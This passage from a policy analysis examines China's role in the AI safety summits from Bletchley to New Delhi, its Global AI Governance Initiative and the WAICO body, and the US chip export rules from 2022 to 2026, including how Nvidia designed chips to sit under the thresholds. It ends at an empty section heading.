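The summary does not identify who proposed what, so it does not show whether Wu's delegation liked any of these ideas. The participants agreed to return to them at the next summits, in South Korea and France.

The agreement also leaves out chips and military AI. The chair noted that someone had raised military use as a further risk, but that it was not the main subject on either day. The two governments could therefore sign without conceding anything on the issues they were fighting about. This made agreement easier, but it also meant that the agreement did little to reduce the pressure on either country to race.

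Some people thought the result lacked substance. The Lowy Institute's *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit* dismissed it as a collection of "commonplace platitudes". Ivana Bartoletti, the chief privacy officer of the Indian technology company Wipro, approved of the Declaration's aims but told CNBC that she hoped for "real teeth" at the next summit. The text deserves the criticism as a guide to what governments would do next. But in 2023 it was still unusual for Washington and Beijing to agree on even general statements about catastrophic risk, and fewer governments would very likely have signed a stronger text, as the document that Western governments agreed on the following day suggests.

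### The testing statement of 2 November

On Thursday Sunak chaired a smaller meeting of governments and companies, and the UK government published a separate chair's statement on testing new models. The statement lists ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The European Union also took part. The companies listed were American, British or French. Alibaba and Tencent attended the summit, according to Concordia AI, but are not on the list.

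The participants agreed that governments should ensure that outsiders test frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release. They would do this with other governments that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". China had more relevant capability than most of the ten, so it was excluded by the condition of "aligned interests". In his speech that day, Sunak more bluntly called the group "like-minded governments".

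Eighteen of the 28 countries that signed the Declaration did not join the testing statement, including China, Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. Most of the others, such as Rwanda, had no frontier developers to test, so their absence weakens a testing regime very little. China's absence means that a large share of the world's advanced models may never go through it.

The participants also planned to share test results with other countries where a model "will be deployed", if they could do so safely. China would get little from this, because the leading Western companies did not offer their chatbots there. The statement does not rule out including China later, since the participants said they would look to expand their cooperation to further countries.

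This text is not legally binding either. The governments "plan" to collaborate and will "explore" staff exchanges. But the text is much more concrete than the Declaration. It names the companies whose models it concerns and sets a deadline for Britain's new AI Safety Institute to have its tests ready in time for the models due in 2024.

The Declaration and the testing statement are easy to confuse. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, Cuéllar (2023) wrote that Britain had persuaded China to sign "the joint commitment on predeployment testing". He was then president of the Carnegie Endowment, which took part in the closing session, but his claim conflicts with the official list of participants. He probably confused the testing statement with the Declaration. The mistake matters because it implies that China agreed to something much closer to joint testing than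 it did.

### Where Wu was on the second day

China's absence from the testing statement raised the question of whether Wu had attended on Thursday. Chinese state media had presented the delegation as attending both days, but Britain did not list China among Thursday's participants, and Wu was missing from the official handshakes and the group photograph. On Friday his ministry said he had attended a ministerial meeting on Thursday, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023). A British government spokesperson would not comment on individual countries. The Chinese ministry told journalists to ask the British about the arrangements and would not explain why China had not agreed to the testing proposal.

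Accounts differ on which meeting Wu attended. Reuters treated it as the one Sunak chaired, and *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) also places Wu at the closed-door meetings of government leaders. Wu's ministry, however, mentioned only a ministerial meeting. There was one that day, as the British summary mentions digital ministers who committed to a joint scientific report. Cuéllar's account of the closing session with Sunak also suggests that Wu was absent. He names several leaders in the room but does not mention Wu, and he recalls that they discussed how best to engage countries "including China", which would have been odd with a Chinese vice-minister present. Most likely Wu sat with the digital ministers and took no part in the session on testing.

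Britain's silence is harder to explain. Reuters offered several possible reasons. Dowden had said on Wednesday that some sessions were for like-minded countries and that it "might not be appropriate for China to join". Britain may have wanted to show a united front behind the testing agreement, which China did not support. Wu was also junior to the others there on Thursday. His rank could explain the photograph, but not Britain's refusal to confirm that he was there. Domestic politics seems a better explanation, since Conservative MPs had attacked the invitation for weeks. When a journalist asked Sunak why China had been excluded from the final day, he did not answer directly, and said he had achieved the outcome he wanted, with China engaged in the process.

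China attended the summit and signed the declaration on the first day. On the second day it supported a shared report on the science of AI, a small step towards exchanging information. The UK government said that Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, would lead the writing, and that experts from the participating countries would advise him. This is real cooperation, but it demands little, because scientists who review research together reveal far less than a government that reports an accident or a test result. The ten countries in the other meeting were planning for joint testing.

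### Seoul: present but not signing

The first test of Sunak's claim that the doubters were wrong came six months later, at the next summit, which South Korea and Britain held in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. China signed neither of the summit's two texts, one for leaders and one for ministers.

| Text | Date | Countries, besides the EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 | Yes |
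| Statement on safety testing | 2 November 2023 | 10 | No |
| Seoul Declaration and its annex on safety science | 21 May 2024 | 10 | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 | No |

*The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024), the leaders' text, lists the same ten countries as the 2 November statement on testing, and the European Union. The leaders referred to that statement in an annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), which later led to a network of safety institutes. They also called for cooperation to "protect and promote democratic values", according to the text published by the UK government. The Bletchley Declaration mentions human rights but not democratic values. Because the Seoul Declaration was a text for a small group, China's absence from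 it is little evidence of what Beijing would have accepted.

China took part in the AI Seoul Summit but is not among the signatories of its *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The signatories were not all Western, and include India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The only other Bletchley countries missing from the statement are Brazil and Ireland, and the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) does not list either as a participant. It lists twenty governments, and China is the only one of them that is not a signatory.

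The most obvious explanation for China's absence from the signatories is that the ministers had become more specific. Their statement, which the UK government announced in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, included an agreement to work on defining the point at which the risks from a frontier model become severe. Such a threshold can lead to rules about particular models, and China might not want to help write those rules in a process led by countries that had already formed an inner group without it. A second possibility is that Beijing had no serious objection to the wording but preferred to put its effort into forums where it had more influence. The list of signatories is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

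Either way, the outcome in Seoul weakens Sunak's boast. At that summit, the first after Bletchley, his government and its Korean partners did not get China's signature, even on a text that India and Saudi Arabia could support.

### Paris and New Delhi

France held the next summit in Paris in February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit, dropping the word "safety" that had been in the Bletchley summit's name. The final statement, on inclusive and sustainable AI, focused much more on access, jobs and energy use than on catastrophic risk. China signed it, but the United States and Britain did not.

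This reversed the positions of 2023, since China now accepted a text that Britain refused. The British government, by then under Labour, complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation in his speech in Paris. Neither country's objection was mainly about China's signature.

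India held the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. This time the United States and China both endorsed the declaration. It was a general text with voluntary initiatives, mostly about spreading the benefits of AI, and did not revive what the two countries had agreed at Bletchley.

### Did China's signature become easier to get?

China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which was mainly about safety and had strong language on catastrophe and loss of control. It did not sign the ministers' statement in Seoul, which was about severe risks, but it did sign in Paris and New Delhi, where the hosts were more interested in growth and access. From Seoul onward, China signed more readily as the summits moved away from safety, but Bletchley does not fit this pattern.

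A better explanation for which texts China signed is how much each one committed governments to do. China signed the Bletchley declaration, in which governments agreed on a danger and left each country to decide what to do about it, and the Paris and New Delhi statements, which set out broad aims. It did not sign the ministerial statement in Seoul, where governments began to work out how much risk is acceptable. On this reading, Beijing is willing to name the danger in public but becomes cautious when the next step might constrain its own developers or give other governments a say over them.

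Four summits are too few to prove this, and the hosts and the state of relations between Washington and Beijing also changed between them. The testing group was also formed between Bletchley and Seoul. If Beijing objected to Seoul because other governments had already set the direction without it, China might have signed a text with the same thresholds had its officials helped write it from the start. The GovAI workshop had made that argument for inviting China early, but Bletchley tested it only on a text that required almost nothing.

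According to Concordia AI, Sunak later told Elon Musk that it was "a good start" for China to sign the same communiqué as everyone else. That was fairer than his claim to have proved the doubters wrong. Truss was too dismissive, because the Declaration gave other governments a public Chinese statement about loss of control that they could quote to Beijing. But she was right that they could not rely on it for anything more, and six months later China would not sign the next summit's statement.

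## China's Global AI Governance Initiative and Beijing's reasons for taking part

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, two weeks before the Chinese delegation promoted it at Bletchley. The occasion was a forum for countries in the Belt and Road, China's scheme for building infrastructure abroad. Five days later, China's ambassador to the UN forwarded the text to the secretary-general (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023). The Initiative is the clearest statement of what Beijing wanted from other governments on AI, but the actions of Chinese officials before and after the summit are better evidence of why Beijing wanted it.

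### The text of October 2023

Many of the requests in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) could have gone into the Bletchley Declaration with little disagreement. Others are complaints about American policy, although the text never mentions the United States by name.

| The Initiative | The Bletchley Declaration | American policy that it answers |
|---|---|---|
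| AI always under human control, and open to review and tracing | Human oversight and transparency | None |
| Testing and assessment by level of risk | Safety testing and risk-based policies | None |
| Joint action against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI | Concern about misuse in general | None |
| Help for developing countries | Much the same | None |
| Equal rights for all countries to develop and use AI | Absent | Export controls |
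| AI available to the public on open-source terms | Absent | Closed American models |
| No "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI | Absent | Work through the G7 and like-minded countries |
| No disruption of supply chains by "unilateral coercive measures" | Absent | Export controls |
| Talks within the UN on an institution to govern AI | "Existing international fora", unnamed | Preference for the G7 and OECD |

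In the line about supply chains, Chinese officials were probably responding to US restrictions on advanced chips as a whole, which had been in place since October 2022. Washington had announced a new chip rule the day before the Initiative was released, but Chinese officials can hardly have drafted and cleared a reply overnight.

Beijing's demand for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules" for all countries affects safety as well as trade. Taken literally, it would permit a strict limit on frontier models, provided that the limit applied equally to OpenAI and Baidu. The demand is much harder to reconcile with the testing statement of 2 November, which ten governments drew up without China. China's absence from the Seoul ministers' statement six months later is consistent with the demand, but does not prove that it was the reason.

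Beijing prefers the UN because China has a veto in the Security Council and good relations with many of the developing countries in the General Assembly.

Chinese officials also meant to use the Initiative at home. TC260, a Chinese committee on cybersecurity standards, held meetings during the week of the Bletchley summit. At those meetings, Gao Lin, an official of the Cyberspace Administration, proposed that the Initiative guide the development of standards, according to SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China.

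### Why China accepted the invitation

China could have had five motives for sending Wu to Bletchley: concern about the risks, a voice in the rules, standing with developing countries, relief from technology restrictions, and information about what others knew. Any one of them would have been reason enough to accept the invitation, so his attendance does not show which applied. His speech does not show this either, since parts of it fit nearly all five. Better evidence would come from actions that China would take for one of these reasons but not for the others, especially actions that require it to give something up.

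The chip controls are a real grievance for Chinese officials, but they explain the officials' complaints better than their attendance. If relief from the controls had been the main aim, the officials should have bargained for it. They could have refused to sign without a line about technology barriers, or stayed at home after the new rule came out. Instead they attended, signed a text that does not mention chips, got no relief and kept going to summits. Xi was still voicing the grievance in July 2026, when he warned against "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* describes as a clear rebuke of American policy.

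There is little public evidence that China took part mainly to gather information. A delegation with that aim would have wanted to hear governments and companies discuss how to test models, but Britain kept China out of that session, and China still attended the summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. China also agreed to nominate experts for the shared scientific report, but this is weak evidence of the motive because anyone can read the report once it is published. The motive can't be ruled out, since outsiders cannot see what Wu's officials reported to Beijing.

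The evidence that Beijing takes part to gain a say in the rules is much stronger. A government with this aim would sign a general text early to secure a place in later talks, be wary of detailed texts drafted by other governments, and build forums where it could do the drafting itself. China has done all of this since 2023. Gao's plan for the standards also fits this aim, because technical standards turn broad principles into requirements for engineers.

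Beijing's wish for standing among developing countries is hard to separate from its wish for a say in the rules, since those countries supply the votes and the audience. Xi launched the Initiative in front of Belt and Road governments, and the Chinese delegation at Bletchley asked for poorer countries to have more say. Neither step required Beijing to give up much. A better test would be a case where it had to choose between these countries and some other interest, and it may soon face one. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download their models. If Beijing stopped the downloads, developing countries would lose a cheap source of advanced AI, and Beijing would be going back on its call for open-source AI, whether it acted from fear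 of misuse or to protect a Chinese lead.

If Beijing is concerned about the risks of AI, the evidence should be in domestic rules that slow Chinese companies down and win the government no credit abroad.

### Concern about AI inside China

The rules on generative AI that Clifford had praised as stringent came into force on 15 August 2023, eleven weeks before the summit. A firm whose chatbot could influence public opinion has to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the regulator. But the rules cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company that trains a powerful model and keeps it in-house is exempt, even though the loss of control that worried the governments at Bletchley could begin with such a model. The regulators also softened several duties between the April draft and the final text in July, which suggests that they were trying not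 to hold the industry back.

Chinese scientists were more worried about the dangers of frontier AI. Yao, one of the conveners at Ditchley Park, co-authored *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* with Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, published on 24 October 2023. Its other co-authors included Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, and Xue Lan, who chairs an expert committee that advises the Chinese government on governing AI. The paper warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems, and called on companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

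These scientists did not speak for the state, but academics in China take a risk if they sign international statements that the government dislikes, and Xue advises officials directly. Their signatures are good evidence that Beijing tolerated such fears in 2023, and weaker evidence that it shared them.

In September 2024 TC260 published an AI Safety Governance Framework to put Xi's Initiative into practice. The framework includes the danger that AI might help people make biological or chemical weapons. It also describes a future system that copies itself, acquires resources and tries to take control from humans, a warning as stark as anything in the Bletchley Declaration. A second version, published in September 2025, gave more space to loss of control. Companies do not have to follow either version.

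Sceptics doubt that Beijing means the same thing by safety as London does. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and officials use it for political stability as readily as for accidents. A model can fail on *anquan* by explaining how to make nerve gas or by criticising the Communist Party. Chatham House argues that "human control" in China effectively means control by party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration. The Initiative partly supports this reading. It opposes using AI to spread disinformation, a position most governments would accept, but it also opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' "social systems and social order". A government could apply that phrase to a foreign chatbot that gives an honest account of the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989.

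The sceptics' reading is the stronger of the two if Beijing is judged by which risks it has backed with legal force. The binding rules of 2023 largely cover content that reaches the public, while the passages about weapons and runaway systems are in voluntary guidance. That is a harsh test, though, because Britain had no binding law on frontier models in 2023 either, and few people took that as proof that Sunak was insincere.

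The two readings are also compatible, because the Communist Party can fear both dissent and runaway AI. Chinese officials can truthfully report a great deal of work on AI safety, but much of it will not help other governments find out, for example, whether a model can design a pathogen.

Most likely, Beijing took part in 2023 mainly to have a say, and its concern about the risks was real but had not yet changed what it required of its own companies. Chinese officials have since written more about frontier risks, but they have put far more diplomatic effort into the rest of the Initiative.

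### From the Initiative to an organisation in Shanghai

China first took the Initiative to the UN. On 1 July 2024, the General Assembly adopted without a vote a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build their AI capacity. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, including the United States. China had co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI that March. Both resolutions are non-binding and exclude military uses.

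That autumn Beijing added a capacity-building plan for developing countries. On 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented a thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Its stated principles include respect for sovereignty, a focus on development, and AI that is safe and controllable. One of the thirteen points is devoted to safety, and most of the others cover areas such as infrastructure, data, industry and standards. Three days before Li presented the plan, the Trump administration had published its own action plan, in which it promised to counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

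Li also proposed a new body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). A year later, on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The signatories included Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Russia and South Africa. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, had joined by early August.

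By November there were 38 founding members. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Three days later, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said China was the first country to do so (Yicai, *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》*, 2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month. When the agreement takes effect is less clear. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November 2026 for both the agreement and the Russian decree accepting it, but the date may apply only to the decree.

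A Council of member states takes WAICO's decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. SESEC lists three priorities for its work:

- training people and sharing technology, so that developing countries benefit from AI;
- matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and building open-source projects together;
- supporting the UN's work on AI and development.

The members have also agreed to reduce risks and promote trustworthy AI, but their priorities do not include testing frontier models. China has separately planned about 5,000 training places through bodies such as the African Union and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, according to Chatham House. The Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that Iranian officials suggested the department at what it calls WAICO's first summit, in Beijing. They also attacked technology restrictions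 and "unilateral coercive measures", a phrase Beijing had used in 2023.

### Addition or rival?

WAICO is independent of the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), although the Initiative had called for talks within the UN. Guterres nevertheless called WAICO a "natural development" of the Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), and WAICO's members have promised to support the UN's work. WAICO offers Beijing advantages that the UN cannot, because China proposed it, hosts it in Shanghai and can start work without US participation.

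Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, tried to measure how far it differs from other efforts. Most of them work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They took fifteen agreements and bodies and gave each a mark of 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on each of several principles, then combined five of the marks:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

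Scores can range from −2 to +3. The Bletchley summit scored −1, the Initiative +1.5 and the plan for WAICO +2. Both Chinese projects combined a clearly positive score on sovereignty and development with membership open to every state and no test of shared values. The only other case was UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which scored +1, but the researchers place it nearer the centre because it is based on human rights. They conclude that a second pole is forming in AI governance.

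The index is weaker evidence about safety than it appears, because a body with full marks for sovereignty, development, openness and safety, and none for rights, would also score +2. The score therefore shows only that WAICO's sponsors also emphasise other things, not that WAICO neglects safety. The researchers also worked from the proposal, before any government had signed. They gave WAICO one point out of five for its institutional structure, but it would now score higher because it has a founding agreement, a secretariat and a list of members.

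No G7 or EU country has joined WAICO, according to The Business Times. Of the 37 members SESEC lists, only Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya had signed the Bletchley Declaration. India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which all signed the Seoul ministers' statement that China did not, are not on the list. Chatham House describes the founders as countries of the Global South, a loose term for developing countries that does not usually include Russia, one of the founders. WAICO has therefore drawn away few of the governments that took part in the Western-led summits, and most of its members had not been invited to Bletchley.

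A health ministry in Zambia or Laos gains little from an agreement between Britain and the United States on testing models, but may gain a good deal from trained staff and a free model. Membership gives these countries an additional option and does not prevent them from working with the West. Kenya, for example, also belongs to the network of AI safety institutes that grew out of the Seoul summit.

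The rivalry is over standards and influence. A government that trains its engineers in Shanghai, builds its services on a Chinese open-weight model and adopts the accompanying technical standards will find it expensive to change later. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have had nearly a billion downloads, according to a South China Morning Post figure cited by Chatham House. SESEC compares WAICO with the Belt and Road and leaves open whether members will adopt Chinese standards in practice. Safety could suffer if those standards resemble China's domestic ones, because new regulators would learn to check a chatbot's political answers but might never learn to check whether it can help with a biological weapon.

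Beijing presents WAICO as open to everyone. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, invited the United States to join before the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen in November 2026. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that others see WAICO as a competitor to Pax Silica, an American project to keep supply chains for chips and AI secure from China. The United States is very unlikely to accept, so Xie risked little by inviting it.

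WAICO has little to compete over on frontier risks, because almost none of its members apart from China build frontier models. A limit agreed through WAICO would bind Moonshot and DeepSeek but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so Beijing has little reason to seek one there. If it wants limits that also apply to its main competitors, it has to negotiate them with Washington.

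## The American chip controls of October 2023 and after

Since October 2022 the United States has limited China's frontier AI without negotiating with Beijing, by restricting the chips that Chinese developers can buy. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised processors working together for weeks or months, and the best of them come from American companies, above all Nvidia. The first rule required a licence to send the most powerful chips to anyone in China, and the Commerce Department would refuse applications by default. The second rule, of 17 October 2023, closed a gap that Nvidia had used to keep selling to China.

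### How Nvidia got around the 2022 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered only chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data. The bureau measured power by multiplying a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers it was working on, and set the threshold at 4,800. The threshold for data exchange was 600 gigabytes per second to and from other chips. This speed matters because chips that train a model together must constantly share intermediate results, and a chip does no useful work while it waits for data.

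Nvidia's A100 reached both limits. It scored 4,992 for processing power, and Nvidia's datasheet gives its link speed as 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia kept the processor but slowed the link to make the A800, which it lists at 400 gigabytes per second and could sell in China without a licence. A spokesperson said the A800 had gone into production in the third quarter of 2022, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new cut-down A800 GPU created because of US export controls*, so Nvidia had a legal substitute at about the time the rule came out. Nvidia later slowed the link on the H100, the A100's much faster successor, to make the H800 for China, which Lenovo Press also lists at 400 gigabytes per second.

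A slower link between chips makes training less efficient, but engineers can divide the work so that the chips exchange less data. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) acknowledged that some chips outside the 2022 limits were "nearly comparable" for training AI models.

### The 2023 rule: total processing performance and density

The new rule dropped the link-speed test, so slowing the link no longer helped. It kept the limit of 4,800 on processing power and gave the measure a name, total processing performance (TPP), and a formula:

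TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that a chip can do per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third, which is most of what a chip does when it trains a model. The TPP formula includes a factor of 2 because the industry counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations. Datasheets already include this doubling, so a chip's TPP is the datasheet's figure for trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length.

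The A100 has a TPP of 4,992. Nvidia lists its speed as 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 312 × 16 = 4,992. The 8-bit calculation gives the same result, because the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long (624 × 8). The datasheet also lists 624 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but the rule excludes this figure because the chip reaches it only when it can skip zeros in the data, a technique called sparsity. The A800 has the same processor and therefore the same TPP.

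A buyer can get around a limit on computing power per chip by using more chips, so the bureau added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip now needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92.

The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres, which gives it a density of about 6.0. If a manufacturer split it into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, but the density would still be 6.0 and all three would need a licence. Four equal chips would not need one, because each would have a TPP of only 1,248, but the buyer would have to link four times as many chips. The bureau counts only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors towards the area, so a company cannot lower the density by adding a large piece of cheap silicon with older, planar transistors.

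The rules also set a second band below these limits. A data-centre chip fell into it if its density was under 5.92 and it had either a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. A seller had to notify the government before sending such a chip to China, and the government had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence. Consumer chips were mostly exempt.

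Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, does about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, and its density is about 2.9. It therefore met neither test for the lower band, and Nvidia could sell it without a licence or notification.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed, gigabytes per second | Licence needed for China, 2022 rule | Licence needed for China, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
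| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H800 (plug-in card) | about 12,100 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | about 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

The H20's TPP was 1.3% below the limit of 2,400, which was clearly deliberate. A manufacturer that knows the exact threshold and has a large market at stake will design a product just below it.

The H20 also outperformed the A100 in ways that the rule did not measure. Its link to other chips was 50% faster, and it could read about 4 terabytes per second from its memory, roughly twice as much as the best A100. Memory speed matters a great deal for running a model, because the chip has to read the model's parameters repeatedly as it generates an answer. The H20 could therefore be better than the A100 at answering users' questions, even though its TPP was less than half as high.

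Better drafting would have helped only up to a point, because any short list of measurements leaves something out, and engineers will look for what it omits. Raimondo expected to update the rules "at least annually", according to Skadden's *BIS Updates October 2022 Semiconductor Export Control Rules* (2023), but each gap stays open until the next update. The Bureau of Industry and Security defended its short notice periods by saying that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment, yet those buyers then had about a year to stockpile A800s and H800s. Governments that tried to define a dangerous AI model by a number, such as the computing power used to train it, would have the same problem with their own developers.

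### Military purpose or containment

The United States justifies the controls on military and human rights grounds. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that China was using advanced computing to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions, and track its citizens "without regard for basic human rights". The bureau applied the controls to the whole country because of what the US government calls military-civil fusion, China's policy of removing barriers between civilian research and the defence industry. An American exporter often cannot tell whether a Chinese customer's chips will end up in a weapons laboratory.

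Beijing responds that the military argument is a pretext for containment, an attempt to hold back China's development as a whole. It has made similar objections to later rules. When Washington extended its trade blacklists to the subsidiaries of listed companies in September 2025, China's Commerce Ministry demanded an end to the "unjustified suppression" of Chinese firms, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Trump endurece regras para evitar que subsidiárias chinesas acessem chips*.

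The American rules give Beijing's reading some support. The 2023 rule cites a law under which national security requires the United States to keep its leadership in science and technology, and a country can lead only if others are behind it. The bureau also wrote that it was worried about chips that can train "frontier AI models", because such models have the most potential in advanced warfare, including drones, automatic targeting, missile guidance and cyber-attacks. Since the same chips serve civilian and military purposes, the practical way to keep frontier AI from the Chinese army is to keep it from Chinese companies too.

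So controls with a military purpose can still have the effect of containing China. A Chinese company that wants chips for medical imaging faces the same presumption of refusal as one that works on missiles. The controls leave out consumer chips and most weaker ones, and American officials could rightly say that a government trying to cripple the Chinese economy would have gone much further. But those exemptions do little for DeepSeek or Moonshot, whose business is frontier models.

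American and Chinese officials also saw the timing differently. The bureau was revising a rule it had issued just over a year earlier. Chinese officials saw the US government describe their access to frontier AI as a military threat and, fifteen days later, sign a statement with them about cooperating on it.

### Chip policy in 2025 and 2026

American policy has since changed direction several times.

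- January 2025: the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world's countries into three tiers for chip imports. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it.
- April 2025: the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, along with any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed or link speed.
- July 2025: the administration reversed itself and promised Nvidia licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from the sales.
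- December 2025: Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 under licence, with 25% going to the government.
- June 2026: foreigners briefly lost access to two models from the American company Anthropic, a restriction on finished models instead of chips.
- July 2026: a US official described H200 sales to China as "minimal".
- 16 November 2026: the Commerce Department issued a rule on Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries' data centres, and Beijing threatened countermeasures.

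In its H20 decision of April 2025, the department brought back the link-speed test it had dropped in 2023 and added a test of memory speed, which its processor limits had not covered. Within eight months the administration went from blocking a chip with a TPP of 2,368 to allowing one with a TPP of about 16,000, more than three times the limit that officials had called necessary in 2023. It is hard to justify both decisions with the same theory of military risk. The government's share of revenue made the controls look more like a tariff, which fit Beijing's account of them.

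In July 2025, however, two weeks after the reversal, China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had hidden tracking or shutdown functions. Officials then discouraged Chinese companies from ordering the chip. Chinese reluctance may therefore explain the low sales of the H200 as much as American caution does.

The November 2026 rule addresses chip rental, which the export controls had mostly left alone. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could still rent time on one in Malaysia or Singapore. American officials knew this in 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security reported that Chinese companies were using data centres abroad and asked the public for ideas. The rule took three more years. In the meantime, Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, told colleagues that China could "access our tech through the cloud", and the House passed his bill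 to stop it, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

The new rule requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a company headquartered in China or with a Chinese parent access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that this equals about 750 H100s or H200s. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that linked data centres that share work count as one. The rule can also apply to chips already in place if the data centre later takes on a large Chinese customer.

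The weak point of any rule like this is that it depends on what the supplier knows, and a data centre could avoid asking who its customers are. To try to prevent that, the department presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use if a data centre will not provide information about its customers, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that officials will judge applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban.

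This rule still sets a threshold, but it applies to a customer's total computing power instead of the power of one chip, which is harder to design around. A Chinese company could rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected data centres and use them to serve a finished model to customers. They would work badly for training a new model because they would be too far apart to exchange data quickly. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use, which leaves some room for argument about what a rented cluster is for.

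The department also began to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers likely routes for chips to reach China. American companies there are exempt if they file reports. The requirement covers Singapore even though it was treated as like-minded on examining AI models at Bletchley, where it was one of ten countries to join the testing statement. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia are founding members of WAICO, where Beijing's complaints about American technology barriers will probably now receive more sympathy.

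The Commerce Department published the new rule but said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. The week before, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, had resigned as chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict sales to Megaspeed. According to ETV Bharat, Trump suggested that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

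Like the 2023 rule, this one came out just before a meeting with China. Trump left for Asia the same day to see Xi, and *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that he often makes threats over technology before such meetings. The two leaders still met, but analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new curbs and an unfinished tariff deal would test how long the goodwill lasted.

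### Have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

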